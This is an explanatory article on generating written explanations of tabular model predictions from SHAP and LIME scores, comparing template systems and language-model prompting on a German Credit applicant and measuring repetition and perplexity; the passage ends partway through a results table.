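# Template and language-model explanations of tabular model predictions: repetition, faithfulness and justification

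## Feature attributions and why they are put into words

A tabular classifier is a program that takes one row of a table and returns the probability that the row belongs to a certain class. Each row stands for a person or a case, and each column, such as age or credit amount, is a feature. A clinic might use a classifier to estimate a patient's risk of diabetes from blood glucose, body mass index (BMI) and age. A bank might use one to sort loan applicants into good and bad credit risks based on their savings and the size and length of the loan. In both cases, developers train the classifier on past rows with known outcomes, then apply it to new people.

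Many classifiers for tabular data return a number with no explanation of how it was produced. One example is a random forest, which combines the output of many decision trees. An explanation method takes the trained classifier, without changing it, and identifies which features influenced a particular prediction. Another program can then turn that result into sentences, either by filling in the blanks of a template or by prompting a large language model.

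An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong prediction. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, trained a random forest on German credit data and got an AUC of 0.67 on applicants the model had not seen. This means that, given one good and one bad credit risk picked at random, the model ranks them in the wrong order about one time in three. Even a perfect explanation of its output would describe only what the model did with an applicant's data. It would not show that the applicant is a bad risk, or that changing one feature would change how the loan turns out.

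### A SHAP calculation by hand

A local explanation explains a model's prediction for one person. For tabular models, it usually consists of attribution scores, one per feature, that show how far each feature pushed the prediction up or down. The most widely used method for computing them is SHAP. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

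SHAP starts from a base value, the average prediction, which is the best guess for a person whose features are all unknown. Suppose a diabetes classifier has two features, glucose and BMI, and a base value of 0.20. For one patient, the prediction is 0.50 with only glucose known, 0.30 with only BMI known, and 0.70 with both. Most classifiers need a value for every feature, so SHAP estimates the prediction with only glucose known by keeping the patient's glucose, filling in BMI values from other patients and averaging the predictions. This shortcut treats the two features as independent, which they may not be. SHAP then divides the 0.50 difference between the patient's prediction and the base value between the two features.

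Glucose alone raises the prediction by 0.30 and BMI alone raises it by 0.10, which leaves 0.10 of the total 0.50 rise unexplained. Removing glucose from the full prediction lowers it by 0.40 and removing BMI lowers it by 0.20, which adds up to 0.60, more than the total rise. The sums don't match because the two features reinforce each other in this classifier, so each one's contribution depends on whether the other is already included. SHAP therefore reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's contribution.

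| Order of revealing | Change when glucose comes in | Change when BMI comes in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, then BMI | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| BMI, then glucose | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Glucose gets a score of 0.35 and BMI 0.15. For any number of features, the score φ of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

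Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that set, and f(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always one half, so the formula gives the values in the table. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, from 4 with two features to 256 with eight and over a million with twenty, so practical software approximates the sum or exploits the structure of the particular model.

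Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up a score for each feature, only this one has all three of the following properties. The base value and the scores sum exactly to the prediction. An absent feature gets a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, its score does not fall. The first property matters most for explanations in words. For example, in a model of financial risk in colorectal cancer surgery, *Interpretable machine learning enables early identification of financial risk and resource optimization* follows one patient from a base value of about 0.388 to a prediction of 0.96, with postoperative complications and a long hospital stay among the features that made up the difference. Each contribution has a definite size, direction and rank, so a written account of the prediction can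 be right or wrong about each of these.

### What a plus or minus sign means

A plus sign means that the person's value for the feature moved the prediction towards the class whose probability the classifier returns, which may be a good or a bad outcome. *Machine Learning Models in Sepsis Outcome Prediction for ICU Patients* notes that positive scores in models that predict deaths from sepsis point to a higher likelihood of death. When there are two classes, their probabilities sum to one, so returning the probability of the other class reverses every sign. If the same diabetes classifier returned the probability of staying free of diabetes, the same patient would start from 0.80 and end at 0.30, with scores of −0.35 for glucose and −0.15 for BMI.

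The sign of a feature's score also depends on the individual. Lundberg and Lee show that, in a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight times the person's value minus the average value. The same feature can therefore raise the prediction for one applicant and lower it for another.

In medicine, the obvious class to treat as positive is usually having the disease. Credit data have no such default, which causes confusion. Cedro and Martens print the scores of a 22-year-old applicant whom their model classed as a good credit risk: credit amount +0.13, age −0.12, housing (rented) −0.04, purpose (a car) −0.03 and sex (female) −0.03. In their accompanying prose account, plus means towards *bad* credit, so the credit amount counts against the applicant and the other four features count in her favour. A reader who took plus to mean "towards the class the model chose"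 would get all five backwards and would believe that the applicant's youth had hurt her, which sounds plausible enough that nobody would question it. The caption above the example calls it a prediction of high credit risk, although the model predicted the opposite.

In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) avoided the problem by fixing the convention in advance. They numbered the classes 0 and 1, gave the language model only the scores for class 1, and instructed it to phrase every contribution relative to that class.

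### The datasets behind most of the tests

The 22-year-old comes from German Credit, one of a few public tables that researchers repeatedly use to test explanation texts. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) has 1,000 applicants and 20 features, and the class to predict is good or bad credit risk. Some recent work uses extracts with fewer features. The copy on OpenML (2024) keeps nine (age, sex, job, housing, savings, checking account, credit amount, duration and purpose), and Cedro and Martens list 11 for theirs.

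According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the data, the loans date from 1973 to 1975 and the widely used version has severe coding errors. Whoever drew the sample deliberately included extra bad loans, so their share, 300 of 1,000, is far higher than it was at the bank. Amounts are in Deutsche Mark and have undergone an undocumented transformation. Sex cannot be recovered, because single men and women who are not single share a code. Yet the example above gives the loan as 3,632 euros and the applicant as female, which shows that a text can match its table in every detail and still be false about the borrower.

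The Diabetes dataset, also known as the Pima data, covers 768 women aged 21 or over. SCI2S's *Pima Indians Diabetes data set* lists its eight features, including glucose, BMI, blood pressure and number of pregnancies. The class to predict is whether a woman is diagnosed with type 2 diabetes within five years of the measurements, according to *Diabetes Prediction Dataset from the Pima Indian Tribe and the NIDDK*. Diabetes is unusually common in the Pima population, and *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians* criticises studies that ignore this when they apply the resulting models elsewhere.

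Stroke is a file from Kaggle, a website where users share data. Cedro and Martens give its size as 5,110 records. It has ten usable features, which *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction* describes: age, gender, hypertension, heart disease, marital status, occupation, place of residence, glucose, BMI and smoking. The class to predict is whether the person has had a stroke. (Cedro and Martens list 11 features here and 9 for Diabetes, probably because they count the outcome column.)

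It is doubtful that the people in the Stroke file exist. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, and found no information on when, where, why or how they were collected. ThePrint calls the first the "stroke prediction dataset", the same name as the file that Cedro and Martens use. The diabetes dataset appears to be different from the Pima data. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) adds that the two files contain thousands of duplicated patients and suspiciously few missing values, and that a journal has retracted three papers that relied on such data. Kaggle replied that datasets like these are for benchmarking. That is a fair defence if the aim is to check whether a sentence reports an attribution score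 correctly, since this requires only a model and its scores. But real patients are needed to check whether a medical reason in the text holds for the patients in the file.

### Why researchers turned to words

A loan applicant can understand "credit amount +0.13" only by knowing that the number is a change in probability, that it starts from the average prediction, and which of the two classes it favours. The score includes none of this information. A full table can contain dozens of scores, which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues describe as dense and hard for non-experts to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues that patients need a plain-language account of what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options, and a list of contributions covers none of these.

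The evidence on clinicians is more mixed. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of the same prediction of heart failure risk. Most preferred the SHAP chart to both a counterfactual (what would have to differ for the prediction to change) and a short if-then rule, though some found the chart's axis labels and units unclear at first. The study did not compare the chart with a written account of the same scores. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) added text to SHAP charts and found that laypeople gained most from wording fitted to their background. Whether the text was generic or tailored made little difference to the doctors, since they could read the SHAP output directly.

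Other results suggest that much of the benefit of written explanations comes from the format itself. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) reports experiments with medical students and with members of the public, who stood in for patients. Participants rated a written explanation above a SHAP chart for comprehension and trust. The text reported scores from a different attribution method, but that method had no clear advantage when both were presented in the same format. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports that clinicians accepted a system's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with a SHAP chart or no explanation.

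The experts who tried a visual tool in *XALIGN* (2026) could see which features were important but found it hard to understand why the model had made a particular prediction, partly because the features interact. Better chart labels would not solve this problem, and the experts suggested adding a summary in words. Cedro and Martens make a similar objection to many of the texts that researchers have since produced. They argue that a list of contributions, even in good grammar, explains what the model predicted but leaves readers to work out why.

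An explanation text can be judged by whether it repeats itself, whether it reports the drivers of the prediction correctly and fully, and whether it gives a reason. A text can do well on one of these and badly on another, as the diabetes patient's case shows. "Glucose raised the predicted risk by 35 percentage points. BMI raised the predicted risk by 15 percentage points." These sentences are correct and complete, but they give no reason, and a classifier with eight features would produce the same sentence eight times. "The risk is high mainly because of the patient's weight" reads more easily but is wrong, because glucose raised the predicted risk more than BMI did. A third version might add that glucose matters because raised levels are an early sign that the body is failing to regulate its blood sugar. That reason is medically sound, but it comes from outside the scores, and the score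 for glucose would still be 0.35 if the reason were false.

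## How templates and language models write an explanation

A generator starts from a prediction, the person's feature values and one attribution score per feature, and has to turn them into sentences. Cedro and Martens gave seven generators the same case, the 22-year-old German Credit applicant, and printed what each one wrote. Credit amount has the largest score, at +0.13. Age follows at −0.12 and housing at −0.04, while duration and sex both have −0.03. (Their shorter illustration lists the loan's purpose where this one has its duration.)

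A positive score here means a push towards bad credit, so only the 3,632 she asked for counted against her. The five scores sum to −0.09, a net push towards good credit, which is the class the model chose. Her case is awkward to explain because the strongest feature, the amount she asked for, pushed towards the other class.

### Filling in the blanks

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers typed questions about a classifier. A language model translates the question into a short command. For example, a question about the three most important features for people older than thirty-five becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". As the language model writes the command, the software blocks any word that would break the command language's grammar. Ordinary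 code then runs the command and produces the answer by putting the results into a template.

To explain one prediction, such a generator sorts the features by the absolute size of their scores and keeps the top few. Absolute size matters here, since sorting by the signed numbers would put the applicant's age last. For each feature it then looks up a name and a description, picks a rank word from the feature's position and a direction word from the sign of the score, and fills in the blanks:

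{name} ({description}) is the {rank} most important feature and has a {positive or negative} influence on the prediction

The result for the applicant is one long sentence that identifies her as instance 613, gives her predicted class as good credit risk, and then repeats the pattern five times. The ranks are written "second", "third", "4th" and "5th", presumably because someone entered only the first few by hand.

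The text never gives her age or the size of her loan. After "Housing", it prints the column description, "Own, Rent, etc.", which lists the options but doesn't show which one applies to her. The ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. The wording is the same for credit amount and age, which differ by 0.01, as for age and housing, which differ by 0.08.

The direction word causes more trouble, because "positive influence on the prediction", coming right after "good credit risk", suggests that the loan amount helped her, when it did the opposite. The template copies the plus sign correctly but doesn't name the class that plus stands for. A developer could fix this for every future applicant by replacing the blank with "pushed the prediction towards {good or bad} credit".

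Slack and colleagues chose templates to keep invented information out of answers in high-stakes settings. They also argued that the answers would not become repetitive, because the system supports so many operations. That is reasonable for a conversation that moves from predictions to errors to what-if questions, but a loan officer who asks the same question about fifty applicants would still get repetitive answers.

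Templates also prevent errors only in the last step, writing the answer. On test questions about German Credit, the best translator turned 63.5% of the questions into exactly the right command, so the system can give a well-formed answer to a question the user didn't ask. Some of these errors may be harmless, since Slack and colleagues found only six questions that the system failed to resolve among over 1,000 typed in a user study on the diabetes data.

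The scores themselves involve a choice too. TalkToModel computes them with SHAP and with four settings of LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one person's data. It keeps the set with the highest value of

Faith = Σ over k = 1…K of the average of | f(x) − f(x with noise added to the top k features) |

Here f(x) is the prediction for the person, K is half the number of features, rounded down, and the average is over 10,000 random draws. If a method has found the features that matter most, changing them should change the prediction a lot. When two methods come within 0.01 of each other, the system selects the one whose ranking is more stable under small changes to the data. The explanation template has no blank for the method, so two applicants could receive identically worded explanations based on different kinds of scores. Cedro and Martens avoided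 this by giving all seven generators the same SHAP scores.

They also wrote a multi-sentence variant, because TalkToModel produces only one sentence and some of their measures compare one sentence with the next. The variant uses the same template but puts a full stop after each feature. For the applicant, it has an opening sentence and four feature sentences, and it omits her sex, the fifth feature. The scores don't justify this omission, since sex and duration both have −0.03.

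### CrystalCandle: templates with values

*CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes a much more elaborate template generator, which LinkedIn built for its sales staff. One of the classifiers whose predictions it explained used over 100 features to estimate how likely a customer was to buy more job-posting slots. The features had names such as job_view_s4, which would mean nothing to a salesperson.

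CrystalCandle has four components. An importer converts the output of different machine-learning platforms into one format, and an interpreter computes attribution scores with SHAP, LIME or a similar method. A narrative generator writes the sentences, and an exporter delivers them to sales dashboards and emails.

Most of the design effort went into the narrative generator, which uses a hand-made hierarchy with four layers. The bottom layer contains the original features. The second groups features that belong in one sentence, such as views per job two months ago and last month. The third groups sentences with nearly the same information, such as one about views and one about viewers. The top layer groups sentences into paragraphs, and the program joins the sentences in each paragraph with words like "and" or "moreover".

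A sentence's importance is the highest score among its features. In a worked example, the two features about job slots score 0.3 and 0.4, so the sentence about job slots gets 0.4. The sentence about views gets 0.6 (from 0.2 and 0.6), and the one about viewers gets 0.3 (from 0.3 and 0.2). Views and viewers are in the same third-layer group, so the program keeps only the higher-scoring sentence, and the salesperson reads about views first and job slots second. Developers can also set thresholds, for example to drop any sentence about views that rose by 10% or less, and give a lower weight to features that predict well but aren't very informative to the staff.

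A typical sentence reads "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month." It gives the values that TalkToModel's template leaves out, but its own template has no blank for whether the change raised or lowered the estimate. A line above the list states that the customer is very likely to buy and that the items below are driving this. The sentence about views would be the same if the rise had lowered the estimate.

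That may do little harm in sales, where explanations give staff something to talk about, but it would be worse in lending. Although LinkedIn never ran the system on credit data, its method is easy to apply to the applicant. The first sentence could combine credit amount and duration, with an importance of 0.13, followed by sentences for her age (0.12) and housing (0.04): "Requests 3,632 over 24 months. Is 22 years old. Rents." She would recognise every fact but could not tell which ones had counted against her.

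Yang and colleagues rejected neural text generation because it needed a large set of example explanations to learn from. LinkedIn had none, since its sales teams rarely write down how they reach decisions about customers. This was a strong argument for templates in 2021, but it is much weaker now that a language model can write an explanation from instructions alone.

### Training a language model on human explanations

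Before prompting became common, researchers who wanted freer text than templates produce had to collect examples written by people. For *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei asked eight computer scientists to describe charts of attribution scores. The charts covered 40 datasets, ten types of model and four attribution methods. The experts wrote 700 explanations, of which 469 passed a manual check for correctness and for answering the questions set. About a third of the human explanations therefore failed, which is a useful comparison when judging those written by programs.

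The 469 pairs of scores and texts form the TEXEN dataset. Burton and colleagues used it to fine-tune T5 and BART, two language models that are small by current standards. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Both models take text as input, so a program wrote the scores into a fixed string listing the predicted class, the top features and their scores, the positive features, the negative features and the least important ones. It also replaced every feature name with a shuffled placeholder such as F4, and another program put the real names back in the language model's output.

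In TEXEN, a plus sign means that a feature supports the predicted class, so the signs on the applicant's features would flip. Her credit amount would enter as something like "F4, −0.13" and her age as "F1, 0.12". The language model would see neither the number 22 nor the word "age". Leaving out feature names and values helped the model apply what it had learned from one dataset to another. But because the model could not know that F1 was an age, it had no basis for commenting on young borrowers and their credit histories.

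BART could still misreport the scores. Burton and colleagues checked the texts that eight versions of it wrote for 30 test cases and found that 25% to 42% of the sentences contained an error or made no sense. Sentences that gave the predicted class were wrong 6% to 15% of the time, but sentences about a group of unnamed features, such as "all the remaining features", were wrong 49% to 91% of the time. To write one of these correctly, the model has to keep track of which features it has already mentioned and check the sign of all the others, which a template generator can do with a few lines of code.

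### Prompting for a story: XAIstories

With larger language models, a developer can describe the task in a prompt instead of collecting examples. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduced XAIstories, which does this with GPT-4. For tabular data, the prompt describes the dataset, what the classifier predicts and what each feature means. It also explains how SHAP works, gives the predicted class and lists the person's value and SHAP score for every feature in a table. GPT-4 must then write a plausible, fluent story about why the classifier might have made this prediction, using only the features with the largest absolute scores. The story can be up to eight sentences long and must end with a summary.

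The original prompt also includes whether the prediction was correct. That is possible with a test dataset, but a bank explaining a new decision doesn't yet know whether the applicant will repay.

Cedro and Martens used a newer version with 16 rules and GPT-4.1 as the language model. The text must have exactly five sentences, start with the features that have the largest absolute scores and make the order of importance clear. It may mention a person's values and compare some of them with the average, but it may not mention the scores. One rule is to interpret why each feature pushed the prediction up or down, and it includes the instruction "Try to introduce external knowledge that you might have." The model adds reasons to its output because the developers requested them.

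The prompt also refers to "node connections", which a table does not have. The phrase is probably left over from a version for graph data, which Cedro and Martens had worked with before. Prompts are easy to reuse, and a stray instruction like this one won't cause an error message.

XAIstories' text for the applicant follows the rules closely. It puts the loan amount first, describing it as above average and suggesting that it "may signal confidence in repayment ability". It describes her age as "notably younger than most" and says other factors outweighed worries about a limited credit history. According to the text, renting might suggest less stability, and a 24-month term, "slightly longer than average", might suggest a manageable repayment plan. The text also says her sex did not sway the prediction much, although sex and loan term have equal scores. None of the reasons comes from the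 scores, and the text gets the direction of effect wrong for both loan amount and age.

For a second version, XAIstories Narratives, Cedro and Martens added four rules to make the text more of a narrative. The rules require a beginning, middle and end with connecting words, an explicit account of causes, fluent prose without lists, and a varied vocabulary with active verbs. The text for the applicant ends with speculation about "broader trends where responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers". It also no longer includes the loan amount, her age in years or the length of the loan, although none of the new rules required removing them.

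*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) gives the language model a ranked list of features with their directions and two measures of how reliable the attribution scores are, instead of an image of the SHAP chart. If the prompt states each direction in words, the language model does not have to interpret minus signs, which is the source of the errors in the applicant's texts.

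### Copying a style: Explingo

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) aims to match whatever style a user prefers. It uses two prompts to GPT-4o, a Narrator that writes the text and a Grader that scores it. The Narrator prompt starts with a single instruction to turn the explanation into a readable narrative. It then lists the top features, sorted by absolute score, as triples of name, value and score, followed by a note on how to read the triples and a line on what the tabular model predicts. The applicant's age would appear as (age, 22, −0.12).

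A user sets the style by writing about three to five example explanations by hand, and the prompt includes some of them. Without examples, the language model described a house's living area as "increasing the price by 16382.07 units". The hand-written examples for that dataset used phrases like "increased its predicted price by about $16,000".

Zytek and colleagues measured the effect of the examples on nine small datasets. All of the Grader's marks below are out of 4.

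| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 machine-written | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

A single example made the texts much shorter and closer to the desired style, but less accurate. Fluency improved partly by definition, because the Grader scores it as resemblance to the examples. Machine-written examples recovered most of the lost accuracy, probably because the system kept only those that the Grader had given full marks for accuracy and completeness. Zytek and colleagues suspect that some hand-written examples contained mistakes or omissions, which the language model copied. Some of the loss may also be grading error. For example, the Grader marked a correct statement about a mushroom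 as inaccurate.

In Cedro and Martens's comparison, the explanation followed the examples almost completely. Each example was one long sentence, and so was the explanation for the applicant: credit amount "increases the predicted value", while age, housing, duration and sex "decrease the predicted value". The sentence gives none of her values, although the prompt contained them. It does not state that the list is in order of importance, or what a higher predicted value would mean for her. A template with one blank for the features that raise the prediction and another for those that lower it could have produced the same text.

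Cedro and Martens then made one version without the examples, Explingo Zero-Shot, and another with their four narrative rules added, Explingo Narratives. The wording for one feature, the applicant's age, shows how much the seven texts differ.

| Generator | Sentences | Wording for age (score −0.12) | Values given for the five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel | 1 | Second most important, "negative influence on the prediction" | None |
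| Multi-sentence template | 5 | The same, in a sentence of its own | None |
| Explingo | 1 | One of four features that "decrease the predicted value" | None |
| Explingo Zero-Shot | 3 | Her "young age" raised the risk | Renting, female |
| Explingo Narratives | 5 | At 22, it "slightly reduced the risk", which suggests that the model favours younger applicants | All five |
| XAIstories | 5 | At 22, a possible worry about credit history, outweighed by other factors | All five |
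| XAIstories Narratives | 5 | A possible sign of less financial experience, outweighed by other factors | Renting, female |

Three of the five language-model texts reverse the direction of her age's effect. Explingo Narratives gets the direction right and includes all her values, but calls the effect slight when it nearly cancelled out the largest score. It ends by saying that the loan amount pushed the decision towards higher risk, although the model had classed her as a good risk.

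### Control, cost and new data

Explanation systems range from templates to language models, depending on how much of the text the developer fixes in advance. TalkToModel fixes every word except the blanks. CrystalCandle fixes the sentences but uses the scores to select and order them. TEXEN's language models generated their own wording, but from a fixed string with the feature names hidden. Explingo with examples doesn't fix the wording, but in practice its output is close to a template. XAIstories fixes little beyond the length, order and tone.

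In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) built a template generator and a language-model generator to explain text classifiers, whose features are words. The template generator searches for groups of neighbouring words with high importance scores and inserts them into hand-written sentences, so even a template can involve a fair amount of computation. They call it faithful by design, meaning faithful to the scores. For the other generator, they gave GPT-3.5 the input text with a score in brackets after each word. GPT-3.5 added associations and summaries that no template contained, but reported the numbers unreliably. In one case it presented two of the least important words as important.

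The more of an explanation's wording a developer writes in advance, the easier it is to correct a mistake permanently. After LinkedIn launched its first alerts, sales staff complained about the sentence "Distinct countries of job posts changed value", which could refer to the countries of the people viewing the posts or to those where employers were looking for talent. Data scientists asked the staff what they needed and rewrote the description, which removed the ambiguity from every later alert. Adding a rule to a prompt has less predictable effects, as the figures that disappeared from XAIstories Narratives suggest. That example is only one text about one applicant, but a developer can't tell from reading a prompt what else a new rule will change.

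Explingo checks each text after writing it, using a second language model called the Grader. If the Grader's score falls below a threshold, the reader gets the ordinary chart instead. This restores some control over what readers see, but the Grader makes mistakes of its own.

A template generator always gives the same words for the same scores, though the scores may vary a little because LIME and some versions of SHAP rely on random sampling. A language model normally picks each word partly at random. Martens and colleagues used the first response they got for each case and noted that repeating the prompt and choosing the best answer would probably improve the results. Cedro and Martens reduced the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model take the most likely word each time, and named the exact version of GPT-4.1 they used. A bank that had to reproduce an explanation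 years later would still depend on the provider keeping that version available, so it would be safer to store the text.

The choice of language model also matters. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) reports no significant difference in quality between explanations based on SHAP and on LIME, but the benefit of supplying such scores depended on which model wrote the text. With them, GPT-4o's mark for relevance to experts rose from 3.79 to 4.13, while Llama-3 showed no significant improvement. Martens and colleagues also found stories from Gemini and Llama less convincing than GPT-4's, though they call this anecdotal. Newer models now outperform all of these, so errors in the applicant's texts are evidence about GPT-4.1 with particular prompts, not about the limits of prompting in general.

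Before CrystalCandle can explain anything, someone has to build a hierarchy and a set of templates by hand with the people who know the model, and a programmer has to turn each template into code. After that, each extra explanation costs almost nothing. Templates can also be reused for similar tasks. LinkedIn used over 80% of the templates from its first alerts in a second set, which cut the preparation time by more than half. Explingo needs only a handful of examples to start, but each text costs money to generate. Writing and grading 2,197 explanations cost about $8.44, or 0.38 cents each, so explanations for 10,000 loan applicants would cost about $38. Checking whether the texts are right would probably cost more than generating them.

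TalkToModel's plain template is the easiest to move to a new dataset because it needs only the new feature names and descriptions. Adapting the part of TalkToModel that reads questions takes more work, but the system does most of it automatically. It adds the new names to its command language, generates 20,000 to 40,000 practice questions from 687 patterns, and uses them to fine-tune the model that translates questions into commands. XAIstories needs a description of the new dataset, which often already exists.

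Explingo users have to write new examples, and the style they choose can require information that the prompt lacks. One set of examples, for a model that detects malicious PDF files, contained phrases like "the larger file size". The prompt gave each file's size but not the typical size, so neither the Narrator nor the Grader could determine whether a file was large. XAIstories' description of a 24-month loan as "slightly longer than average" raises the same problem. Cedro and Martens prompt the language model to consider averages, but they list only the descriptions, the prediction, the applicant's values and the scores as inputs. Unless the dataset description included the average loan term, the language model made this comparison without it.

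## How repetition is measured and when it matters

A template generator repeats itself within one explanation, by using the same sentence for every feature, and across explanations, by giving each person the same text with the blanks filled in differently. A loan applicant who gets a single letter can notice only the first kind of repetition, while a loan officer who reads fifty letters will mostly notice the second. The two kinds need separate measures because a text can have varied wording and still be almost identical to the next one.

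### Counting repeated words

A bigram is a pair of neighbouring words. The distinct-bigram ratio is the number of different bigrams in a text divided by the total number, so a text in which no bigram recurs scores 1. For example, the explanation of the diabetes patient is "Glucose raised the predicted risk by 35 percentage points. BMI raised the predicted risk by 15 percentage points." It has 18 words and therefore 17 bigrams. Five of them occur twice ("raised the", "the predicted", "predicted risk", "risk by" and "percentage points"), which leaves 12 different bigrams and a ratio of 12/17, or 0.71.

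The type-token ratio does the same for single words. The explanation has 11 different words out of 18, which gives 0.61.

Both ratios fall as a text gets longer. If the classifier had eight features with one-word names and the template used the same sentence for each, changing only the name and the number, the distinct-bigram ratio would be 36/71, or 0.51, and the type-token ratio 23/72, or 0.32, even though the sentences would be no more alike than before. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, note that psychologists ran into this problem when they studied children's speech. Children repeat words as they talk, so the total number of words grows faster than the number of different words.

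Liu and colleagues' remedy is to divide by the number of different words one would expect in a text of that length if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely:

Corrected ratio = N / ( V × [ 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C ] )

Here N is the number of different words, C the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. On one set of everyday dialogues, the correction raised the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62. But it has almost no effect on a text as short as an explanation. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the expected number of different words in the 72-word diabetes text is 71.9, so its type-token ratio stays at 0.32. Comparing texts of similar length is safer.

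### Why perplexity rewards repetition

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of m tokens,

Perplexity = exp( −(1/m) × Σ ln p(token i, given the earlier tokens) )

If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Researchers often treat a low value as a sign of fluent writing, because awkward or garbled text is hard to predict. But repetition can also lower perplexity, because repeated text is very easy to predict.

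Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, tested this on 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. The average perplexity was 412. It fell to 50 when they repeated the last five tokens of each passage once, and to 8 when they repeated them twelve times. By this measure, the damaged passages scored far better than the originals. Perplexity also tends to be higher for short texts. In a related test, deleting the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280.

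A list of attribution scores has the same effect on a language model as Wang and colleagues' damaged passages. Cedro and Martens wrote two six-sentence explanations of the German Credit prediction for the 22-year-old, one a list of features with their scores and the other a connected narrative. They measured the perplexity of the first sentence, then of the first two, and so on.

| Sentences included | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
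|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 491.33 | 65.44 | 17.75 | 9.27 | 6.27 | 4.65 |
| Narrative | 117.86 | 30.26 | 17.79 | 18.46 | 20.97 | 15.10 |

After three sentences, the list and the narrative have equal perplexity. From then on, the language model can predict nearly everything in the list except the names and numbers, because the list repeats its pattern, while the narrative keeps introducing new wording. On perplexity alone, the list would rate much better than the narrative.

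Perplexity has other weaknesses as a measure of quality. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that if a language model of a common design predicts a text accurately and confidently, there is another text with very low perplexity that the model predicts wrongly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found that when they replaced assumptions in SHAP narratives with less reasonable ones, perplexity rose in all but five cases. Because unusual wording and spelling mistakes also raise perplexity, they recommend using it only to pick out passages that deserve a closer look.

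### Combining the two measures

Cedro and Martens tried to correct for the effect of repetition by combining perplexity with the distinct-bigram ratio:

Fluency-Diversity Rate = (distinct-bigram ratio)² / ln(perplexity)

A higher score is meant to indicate more fluent and varied writing. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for repetition, and the logarithm keeps large perplexities from dominating the result. The list has a distinct-bigram ratio of 0.62 and a perplexity of 4.65, so it scores 0.62²/ln 4.65 = 0.25. The narrative has a ratio of 0.92 and a perplexity of 15.10, and it scores higher, at 0.92²/ln 15.10 = 0.31, even though its perplexity is more than three times the list's.

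This is one of seven measures they propose for telling a narrative from a description. Another, the Continuous Structure Rate, is the relative rise in perplexity when the sentences are shuffled. The rise should be larger for a connected account, where each sentence depends on the ones before it. It was 52% for the narrative and 40% for the list.

The other five all start from how quickly perplexity falls as sentences are added. Cedro and Martens fit the curve

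y(x) = A × r^x + C

to values like those in the table above, where x is the number of sentences, C is the level at which perplexity settles and r is between 0 and 1. The smaller r is, the faster the fall. They then divide r by the square of another quantity: the distinct-bigram ratio, the type-token ratio, the share of words that are connectives (such as "and" or "although"), the share that are verbs, or the share that mark cause and effect. Low scores count as more narrative.

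Their reasoning is that each sentence in a good story makes the next easier to predict. Repetition has the same effect, which is why the list had the lower r (0.13 against 0.15). Dividing r by the distinct-bigram ratio or the type-token ratio penalises repetition directly, but dividing by the share of verbs or connectives does not, since a template can repeat the same verb in every sentence.

### Seven generators on six datasets

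Cedro and Martens compared the seven generators on German Credit, Diabetes, Stroke, Compas (criminal risk assessment), Fifa (football match statistics) and Student (school performance). For each of the six datasets, they trained a random forest, drew 30 cases from the test set and computed SHAP scores. With seven texts per case, this gave 1,260 explanations. They used GPT-4.1 to write the language-model texts and Llama 3.1 8B to measure perplexity.

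The table gives average results for the three credit and clinical datasets.

| Dataset | Distinct bigrams, TalkToModel | Distinct bigrams, multi-sentence template | Distinct bigrams, XAIstories | Perplexity, TalkToModel | Perplexity, XAIstories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
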